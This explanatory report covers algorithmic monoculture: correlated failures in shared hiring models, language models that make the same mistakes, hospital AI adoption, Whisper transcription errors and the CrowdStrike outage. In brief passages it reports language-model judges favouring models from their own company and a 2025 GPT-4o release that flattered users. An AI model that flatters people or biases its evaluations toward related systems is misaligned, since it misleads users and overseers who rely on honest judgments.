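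Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of the applicants for a position.

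Employers made the final decisions. But positions received an average of 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues assume that recruiters rarely looked at people the model had not recommended. They had no data on how managers used the recommendations, so they could not check this. "Rejection" in their study therefore means that the model did not recommend the applicant.

The 1,746 positions used about 555 models. Of these, 42 served more than one employer, which is monoculture in the strictest sense. Very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, but those who did got the same score from both.

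More often, applicants faced different models that shared major parts. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against someone at several employers for most of a year. Hospitals that run the same sepsis model don't share input data in this way, because each takes its own measurements.

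### Measuring how often the same people fail

Some people will fail everywhere by chance. To separate chance from overlap, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure called outcome homogenization in their 2022 paper, *Picking on the Same Person*. It divides the observed share of people who fail at every institution by the share expected if the institutions decided independently. For *k* institutions with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the expected share is

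*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

Suppose 100 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects 40 of them. If the decisions are independent, the expected share of applicants rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

| How the employers decide | Rejected by all three | Outcome homogenization |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6.4 on average | 1 |
| With different but similar models | 16 | 2.5 |
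| With one identical model | 40 | 6.25 |

Every employer rejects 40 people in each row, so none of them could tell from its own records which row it was in.

For two institutions that both have failure rate *p*, the measure equals 1 + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Here *r* is the correlation between their decisions about the same person, whereas earlier it was the correlation between whole hospitals failing in the same year. The largest possible value depends on the failure rate. Two identical models that each reject 40% of people score 2.5, and two that each reject 10% score 10. Comparing the measure across settings with very different failure rates is therefore risky.

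The 2022 paper also tested whether shared parts cause overlapping failures. The researchers used census and credit data to train sets of models, either on the same sample of people or on separate samples from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical under both approaches, but the models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often. This is a mildly encouraging sign about version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, whose local copies are trained on different patients.

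In an experiment with photographs, however, models built on a shared pretrained image model overlapped less in their failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of the expected result. What two models share is therefore an unreliable guide to how much their failures will overlap.

### Rejected by every model

Among people who applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. Among those who applied to four, they rejected 10% from all four. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the overall average, these figures would be about 0.02% and 3%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions. The study's baseline accounts for this by using the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. The observed rate of rejection from every position was above that baseline for every number of applications.

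The 4% figure represents about 21 people, because only 522 of the 3.37 million applicants applied to exactly ten positions. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one.

People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who reach ten applications probably include an unusually large share who were turned down earlier. This would push the observed rate above the baseline even if the models were independent.

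A simulation in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran their stored game results through its other models. This produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. No one failed every model, and the least successful person was recommended by 52, or about 11%.

Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, a more realistic version of the analysis drew models at random from a smaller set for each person. The set contained only models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced, an average of 145 models per person. The share of people rejected by every model drawn first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, whereas it would have done so at 10 if the decisions had been independent.

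The gap arises because people differ in how many models recommend them. Someone with an average 58% chance of a recommendation from each model has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of failing ten in a row. The person whom only 52 models recommended would fail all of ten random applications about 33% of the time, and all of 25 about 6% of the time. A few such people can keep the rate of total rejection well above zero long after almost everyone else has been recommended.

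It's unclear how many of these rejections were mistakes. If somebody would do badly in all ten jobs, ten competent interviewers would all reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have performed, so their study shows that rejections were correlated, but not that errors were.

### The comparison with 83,000 test applications

To see whether overlap is normal in hiring, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which applications got a callback. Some of the companies probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have all used the same vendor.

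| Applications per invented applicant | Expected to get no callback | Got no callback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The results were close to what would be expected under independence, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralized screening.

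But this comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists generally did not send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as coming from the same applicant if they matched on name, race, gender and several other traits. The economists had chosen the remaining details to make the résumés equally appealing, so employers had few real differences between applicants to agree on. Their decisions might have looked independent even if they had all used one vendor. Sending the same real applicants through several vendors' models would be a better test.

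### Passing overall and failing by position

Bommasani and colleagues also tested for racial disparities. US guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A hiring process shows adverse impact if the ratio is below four-fifths and the difference is statistically significant. A finding of adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

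Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result, and the company says it works to remove bias from each of its models.

However, the guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. These 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If those applications had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group's, another 11,513 would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

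Averaging across positions can hide this because positions differ in which group they favor. Suppose the vendor's models recommend 30% of Black and 60% of White applicants for one position, and 60% and 50% for another. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two positions, the overall rates are 45% and 55%. The overall ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the ratio at the first position is 0.5.

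About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the extent of the problem is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures are too low, partly because many positions had too few self-reports to test.

The result of a vendor's audit can therefore depend on how the audit combines data from different employers. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the city's official guidance appears to let an auditor merge a vendor's data from several employers. Such an audit could have found no adverse impact in pymetrics's models. An employer with enough applicants could find adverse impact in its own records, but it could not find out that a person it rejected had also been rejected by nine other companies.

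### Why failing everywhere may be a distinct harm

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an employer that hires for a silly reason, such as a liking for purple shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong the people it turns down. Applicants have no general right to a sensible decision from a private company, and they can apply to another.

That changes if every company has the same arbitrary rule. A model can pick up such a rule by accident. If the few graduates of one college in its training data happened to be poor employees, it may learn to reject everybody from that college, and it will do so wherever employers use it. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life, such as employment or credit, needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule serves the employers' interests, that may not be enough to justify the exclusion.

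They propose making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to find and remove every arbitrary rule. They warn that competition between vendors may not be enough. Deep-learning medical models, for instance, draw disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York, so rival products could fail the same kinds of patient in the other 47 states.

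### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each employer would use alone and no shock or software fault occurs.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

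Here is an invented example with three candidates, one excellent and two equally mediocre.

| Where the ranking puts the excellent candidate | A firm's own evaluators | The shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list. They lose the excellent candidate whenever that person is third, which happens 15% of the time.

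If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that hires first misses the excellent candidate 40% of the time. The second firm then misses the same candidate if its evaluators rank that person third (20%), or second behind the mediocre candidate who is still available (10%). Both firms therefore miss the excellent candidate 12% of the time (40% × 30%), which is less often than if they shared one more accurate evaluation.

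Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

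The effect tends to be small. In one example, the total quality of the people hired fell by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, by about 0.2%. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the invented example, sharing is better when the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last less than 12% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

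*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage when any number of firms each choose the source of advice that suits them best. The people hired are always worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of choices. This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.

The guarantee requires, roughly, that every source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how far sources can violate this condition, there is no limit on the loss. A biased score can violate it, as the cost-based health score probably did when it ranked some sicker Black patients below healthier White ones.

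### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With a shared ranking, one employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on down to the ninetieth. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because each hire removes a competitor.

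They draw on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024), which studies a market with many firms and applicants. When firms share a score, fewer people pass any given cutoff, so the firms have to lower it to fill their jobs. The same number of people get hired, and more of them get their first choice of employer. But sharing a score changes who isn't hired. A strong applicant with one unluckily low score is rejected everywhere, whereas separate evaluations would give that person many chances to impress someone.

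This reply carries some weight against the pymetrics study, which counts recommendations, not jobs. If the models had disagreed more often, more people would have reached a recruiter, but the employers would presumably have hired the same number. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing the first screen is usually of little benefit to someone who doesn't get the job. The rejected applicants could also apply to employers that did not use pymetrics.

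Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, since a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. That argument applies poorly to the pymetrics system, which kept the same game results for 330 days.

The case better supports their suggestion that a single algorithm is easier to inspect. Five researchers examined 1,746 positions at 156 employers using one vendor's records. If each employer had used its own method, the researchers would have needed 156 sets of records. But they depended on pymetrics agreeing to share its data, and they worry that their critical findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

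A single algorithm can also contain diversity if it is an ensemble, which combines several models, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three systems: one shared estimate of each candidate's quality, a separate estimate for each firm, and a shared average of those separate estimates. The average produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, with the single shared estimate further behind. With the average, each hiring decision uses all the firms' estimates instead of just one.

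An ensemble also helped with perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, which is that employers sharing an algorithm may never learn about good candidates it wrongly rejected. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms gave better knowledge of who the best candidates were than one ordinary shared algorithm did, and an ensemble did as well as the separate algorithms.

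They acknowledge that building a true ensemble may be impractical. To reproduce the diversity of many hiring managers, a vendor would have to ask all of them for their opinions, which could defeat the purpose of an algorithm. Hiring managers are not independent either, because they share biases such as a preference for attractive candidates and a dislike of foreign accents. The realistic alternative to a shared algorithm would therefore have correlated failures too, though perhaps fewer.

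### Missed diagnoses have no quota

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. Their argument about exclusion relies on a fixed number of jobs, so that when one person is rejected, someone else can be hired. If a model misses a skin cancer, nobody else gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Their example without a fixed number of places is film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, and they accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people there.

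Employers also get feedback that hospitals lack when diagnosing patients. An employer that sets its hiring threshold too high is left with unfilled jobs and knows to lower it. A hospital doesn't know in advance how many of its patients have sepsis, so it has no comparable sign that its threshold flags too few of them.

Sharing a model does not necessarily increase the number of missed diagnoses. If each of 1,000 patients with a disease visits one hospital, and every hospital's model misses 20% of cases, the models will miss about 200 patients whether or not they are identical. Sharing matters when patients get a second opinion. If all 1,000 go to another hospital with an independent model, about 40 will be missed twice. If the second hospital runs the same model on the same images, about 200 will be. About 160 more people are missed twice, and no other patients benefit. New images or a skeptical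 doctor would reduce that number.

Sepsis develops so quickly that patients probably rarely get a second opinion from another hospital. A shared sepsis model is therefore a concern mainly because it could fail at many hospitals in the same period, and less because it could fail the same patient at several hospitals. Patients with skin cancer usually have more time to see another doctor.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a study led by Connor Toups at Stanford, compared diagnostic models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy results. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the models were all correct or all wrong on the same image of darker skin more often than they would be if their errors were independent. On light skin, this happened slightly less often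 than independent errors would produce. The dermatologists showed no such racial difference.

The evidence is limited because it comes from two dermatologists and a small set of images. The measure also counts both shared successes and shared failures, so it does not show how many cancers every model missed. But the models were different products, so the result suggests that a second opinion from another vendor's model could be less useful to patients with darker skin.

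Some medical decisions do have a quota. A care management program may have places for only 3% of patients, and an intensive care unit has a fixed number of beds. The fixed-number argument applies here, but it only shows that the same number of people will get help. With the cost-based risk score, many places in care programs went to healthier people, even though the number of places did not fall.

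## General-purpose models that make the same mistakes

An employer that doesn't want to reject the same applicants as its competitors can buy its screening model from a different vendor, and a hospital can do the same. How independent their decisions become depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Researchers have compared far more large language models than sepsis scores or hiring models. Large language models are trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. They are general-purpose, so the same model can rate résumés, answer exam questions or draft a clinical note.

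*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which record each model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

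Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Most of Hugging Face's questions have nine, so random wrong answers to those would match a ninth of the time.

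| Leaderboard | Match expected by chance | Average match | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% | 100% |

On Helm, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's expected match rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. Buyers generally want accurate models, and those are the ones whose errors overlap most.

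Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. On Helm, one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

In a simulation of hiring, using different models still made firms' decisions somewhat more independent. The researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that all had the same opening and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. If each of the 20 firms used a different model, about 20% would get none, though some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable.

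In the simulation, firms hired the best people when they used recent models from different companies, even though those models overlapped more than models picked at random. The firms gained more from the models' greater accuracy than they would have from greater diversity.

### Using one model to check another

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If *p* is the error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

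*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). This is 5.5 times the rate for independent errors, so the outcome homogenization is 5.5.

Suppose an institution uses the second model to check the first and accepts any answer they agree on. The table assumes 1,000 questions with four answer choices each, of which the first model gets 100 wrong. When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time in the first column and 60% of the time, the Helm average, in the second.

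| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model is also wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 33 |
| Mistakes that disagreement reveals | 97 | 67 |

The correlation of 0.5 is invented. Kim and colleagues' main measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

They did test using one model to judge others, which developers often do because human graders are slow and expensive. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. A hospital that has one model grade another's notes would therefore need clinicians to check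 a sample of the grades.

### How much agreement is too much

Kim and colleagues calculate chance agreement by assuming that every wrong answer is equally likely. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the amount of excess agreement depends heavily on assumptions like this one. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

Suppose that in the earlier example about 18% of questions are hard. Each model gets 55% of the hard questions wrong, independently of the other, and neither gets an easy one wrong. Each model is then wrong about 10% of the time, and both are wrong on about 5.5% of all questions, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. That correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

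To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that a model with ability *θ* handles an item correctly is

Φ(*aθ* + *d*),

where *d* is higher for easier items, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Any correlation left over after fitting this formula counts as excess. When the researchers gave every item the same difficulty, the Helm models looked strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. It also shrank on Hugging Face, but some remained.

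The method estimates a separate difficulty for each answer choice. If most models choose the same wrong answer, it attributes their agreement to that answer being tempting rather than to the models being alike. That seems fair if the question is confusing, but less so if the models all learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

The result also depends on which models are compared. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests appeared uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but correlations emerged as the researchers added other kinds of model. If all 40 forests are wrong about the same person, the method counts that person as a hard case unless a different kind of model gets the answer right. OpenAI's models on Helm showed the same pattern.

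The small excess on Helm could therefore mean that its models are largely independent, or that they are too alike for the data to show it. The Hugging Face data are more informative. The models there formed two clusters that seemed to depend on who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide in advance what kinds of agreement to expect.

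This dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since a patient whom two models misjudge suffers the same harm either way. If models fail together because they share training data or components, a differently built model should help. If the cases are hard for any model, changing vendors won't help much, and the institution would probably do better to gather more information or ask a person.

### Shared forecasting errors and the people who might copy them

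Forecasts are a useful test because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise."

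That conclusion is probably too strong, because this measure also has a baseline problem. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where half the answers are yes. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, since both are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Poor forecasters can therefore have highly correlated errors even if they share nothing. The three models were much less accurate than the Metaculus community, with average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 compared with 0.08. The human correlations also come from other research that used different questions.

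All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common mistake.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20, but both tend to move toward the truth as news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for this, a 10-point gap between the models and the community's earlier forecast was associated with a further shift of only about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

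This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later forecasts were also made soon after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

Some of the influence may have run the other way, from people to the models. Before ChatGPT's launch, the community's biases across five topics closely resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had inherited human biases from their training text. With only five topics, neither correlation was statistically significant, so this explanation is only plausible.

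### Which shared errors retraining can remove

If rival models fail together because they learned from the same data, a developer might try to train several models that fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026) studies when this is possible with only one dataset. Its results concern models that give yes-or-no answers, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

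Some errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. Different choices would have produced a model that judged the same person correctly, so training several models on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of every model failing falls exponentially with the number of models, provided the training method is "replicable". A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples of data when the random choices are held fixed.

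Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified applicants, and the shared dataset has 1,000 records. The dataset has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. In that case, every model trained on it might reject the group's members, however many times the developer retrains. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 records.

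Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. The amount required grows with the logarithm of 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the acceptable chance that all the models fail a given person. Ideally, each model would have its own independent dataset. If a model has a 20% chance of failing a person, three models trained on independent datasets of the same size would all fail that person less than 1% of the time. But developers of language models all draw on large parts of the public internet, so a group missing there could be missing from every vendor's data.

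### How language models reach hospitals

In a national survey of 2,203 US hospitals in 2025, 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content. Use of generative AI integrated with the electronic health record rose very quickly, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 figure, but the 2024 survey, reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), asked only about integrated tools.

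Health record vendors are one of the main channels through which hospitals get AI tools. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got the tools only from their record vendor, as did 67% of those that used AI for discharge summaries. By March 2026, more than 85% of Epic's customers were using its AI tools, according to HIT Consultant (2026). These tools include Art, an assistant for clinicians, and Emmie, an assistant for patients.

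The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is drafting clinical notes with tools that listen to conversations between clinicians and patients. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 63% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic's software belonged to health systems that had adopted such a tool by June 2025 or were installing one. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of the installations.

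Epic released its own note-writing tool in February 2026, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reported. According to Advisory Board (2025), Microsoft's Dragon technology was to transcribe the conversation and Epic was to turn the transcript into a note. A hospital that switches to Epic's tool from DAX Copilot, which is also a Microsoft product, may therefore get different note-writing software but much the same speech recognition.

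A third channel opened in September 2026, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's records. Clinicians can ask, for example, what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with links to the chart. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that the connection is read-only. ChatGPT therefore cannot write an error into the record itself, but a clinician who relies on a bad summary could.

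ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Epic said the connection uses freely available interfaces, so other AI developers could presumably build similar links, which would give hospitals more choice.

The hospital surveys count only products and suppliers, so they can't show how many independent models hospitals rely on. Even the "self-developed" tools reported by 29% of hospitals using generative AI may not add much variety. Richwine and colleagues think most of these are commercial models that hospitals have modified, for instance by writing their own prompts.

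### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI introduced in 2022, is a well-documented example of a flawed base model used in a medical product. The company Nabla built a tool on it to transcribe medical visits. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Whisper-based tools, and Nabla's had transcribed about seven million visits, according to the Associated Press investigation summarized in Slator's *OpenAI’s Transcription Tool Whisper Faces Bad Press for Healthcare Hallucinations*.

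Whisper sometimes added words that nobody had said. One transcript mentioned a nonexistent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics", according to Fortune (2024). Shibu (2024) reported in *Doctors Are Using AI to Transcribe Conversations With Patients* that, in a study of 13,140 audio clips, 312 transcripts (2.4%) contained invented text. The researchers judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. The 2.4% rate doesn't carry over directly to Nabla's customers, whose recordings were longer and went through Nabla's own software.

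Software developers said Whisper tended to invent text during pauses, background noise or music. Every clinic has pauses and noise, so every clinic using the tool was exposed, though they would not all have seen the same false sentence. Allison Koenecke, one of the researchers, found that running Whisper again on the same file produced different inventions, as quoted in Futurism's *Generative AI and medical documents. What could go wrong?*. Comparing two transcripts of the same recording might therefore have exposed many of the inventions.

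Nabla's customers could not check old notes against what patients had said, because the tool erased the original audio. Nabla's chief technology officer cited "data safety reasons", according to the Associated Press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). A doctor who read the draft soon after a visit could still rely on memory. Outside researchers found the flaw by testing Whisper itself, without any hospital's records, whereas with Epic's first sepsis model they had needed both the product and patient records.

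OpenAI had recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", where errors could have serious consequences. By 2026, OpenAI was itself selling a product for clinicians. Note-writing tools have also gone from early experiments to routine use in hospitals, and Nabla's was not among the three leading products at Epic hospitals in 2025. The 2024 error rates are for an older model, so they aren't reliable estimates for current tools.

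### Why these tools are harder to validate than a sepsis score

A hospital can test a sepsis score against later diagnoses, and software can do most of that testing. A clinical note has no later diagnosis to be tested against. Every sentence in a discharge summary can be true while the summary leaves out an allergy, and somebody has to read the chart to find the omission. Testing written summaries therefore usually requires doctors' time or another model with the weaknesses described above.

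For the Epic connection, OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical uses, and they rated 99.1% safe. The lowest figure for any use was 97.9%, for reviewing medication history and safety, where about one response in 50 was not rated safe.

These are good results, but 4,363 ratings over 27 uses average only about 160 per use. If all 160 ratings for one use are "safe", the true rate of unsafe responses could still be nearly 2%. Averages also don't show whether the failures cluster in one kind of patient. If they do, all seven launch partners might be failing that same kind of patient.

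Results from one hospital are also hard to apply to another because prompts differ. One hospital may ask for a brief summary and another for a complete list of problems, and some clinicians type their own questions. Each hospital is testing a combination of model, prompt and patient records. Differences in prompts could make failures less correlated, but they also make it harder to recognize that two hospitals have the same problem.

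In 2024, hospitals that reported robust local evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to plan to use generative AI within a year than to already use it. Everson and colleagues caution that the science of checking whether generative tools are valid and safe is still emerging, and that some hospitals are adopting these tools without complete safeguards.

A vendor can also replace the model that a product runs on. Epic's first sepsis model has not changed for its remaining users, so a 2021 test of it still applies to what they run today. ChatGPT for Healthcare ran on GPT-5 models when OpenAI announced it in January 2026. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, a hospital's earlier test applies to a system its clinicians no longer use, even if the product's name and the hospital's own prompts stay the same.

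## Three vendor changes that reached many users at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack, and millions of Windows machines crashed. This is the best-measured case of a vendor change disrupting many hospitals at once, though it did not involve an AI model. Two AI incidents followed in 2025, and both took much longer to recognize than the crash. OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and faults at Anthropic made some answers from its Claude models worse.

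### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike releases new versions of its Falcon program in stages. It also sends out small files that describe new attack patterns. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president of the company, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that these files go out 10 to 12 times a day. The July 19 update was one of these files.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that had 21 fields, although Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch dated from February. It did no harm at first because earlier patterns had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. When one of the new patterns required a specific value there, Falcon tried to read the missing value, ran past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

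CrowdStrike's checks missed the problem because they relied on the same assumptions. The test patterns also had a wildcard in the last field, and the program that checked new files was written to expect 21 values from Falcon. CrowdStrike had already released four patterns of this type in March and April without trouble.

CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers in a single release at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by GeekWire.

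CrowdStrike's review does not identify who noticed the crashes first, but this hardly matters because every affected customer could see them. Repair was slow because the corrected file could not reach a machine that had already crashed. Staff had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the bad file. CrowdStrike offered automated methods from July 22, and by July 29 about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

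### What hospitals lost

A team at the University of California, San Diego was already scanning hospital networks from the internet to detect ransomware attacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues used those scans to look for disruptions on July 19. They examined 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic's record software and found disruptions at 759 (34%).

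The researchers used two methods to detect disruptions. One probed each hospital's internet addresses and recorded a disruption when the number that answered differed from its recent level by at least two standard deviations. The other tested the connections that outside software uses to request patient records. The first method alone identified 460 hospitals, the second alone identified 206, and both identified another 93.

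The researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 disrupted services did.

| Kind of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 (22%) | Viewing scans and patient records, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 (15%) | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 (5%) | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant to care, or not identified | 631 (57%) | Donation pages, software still in testing |

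Most disruptions were short, with a median of 5.1 hours for the record connections. In the address scans, 58% of disruptions ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

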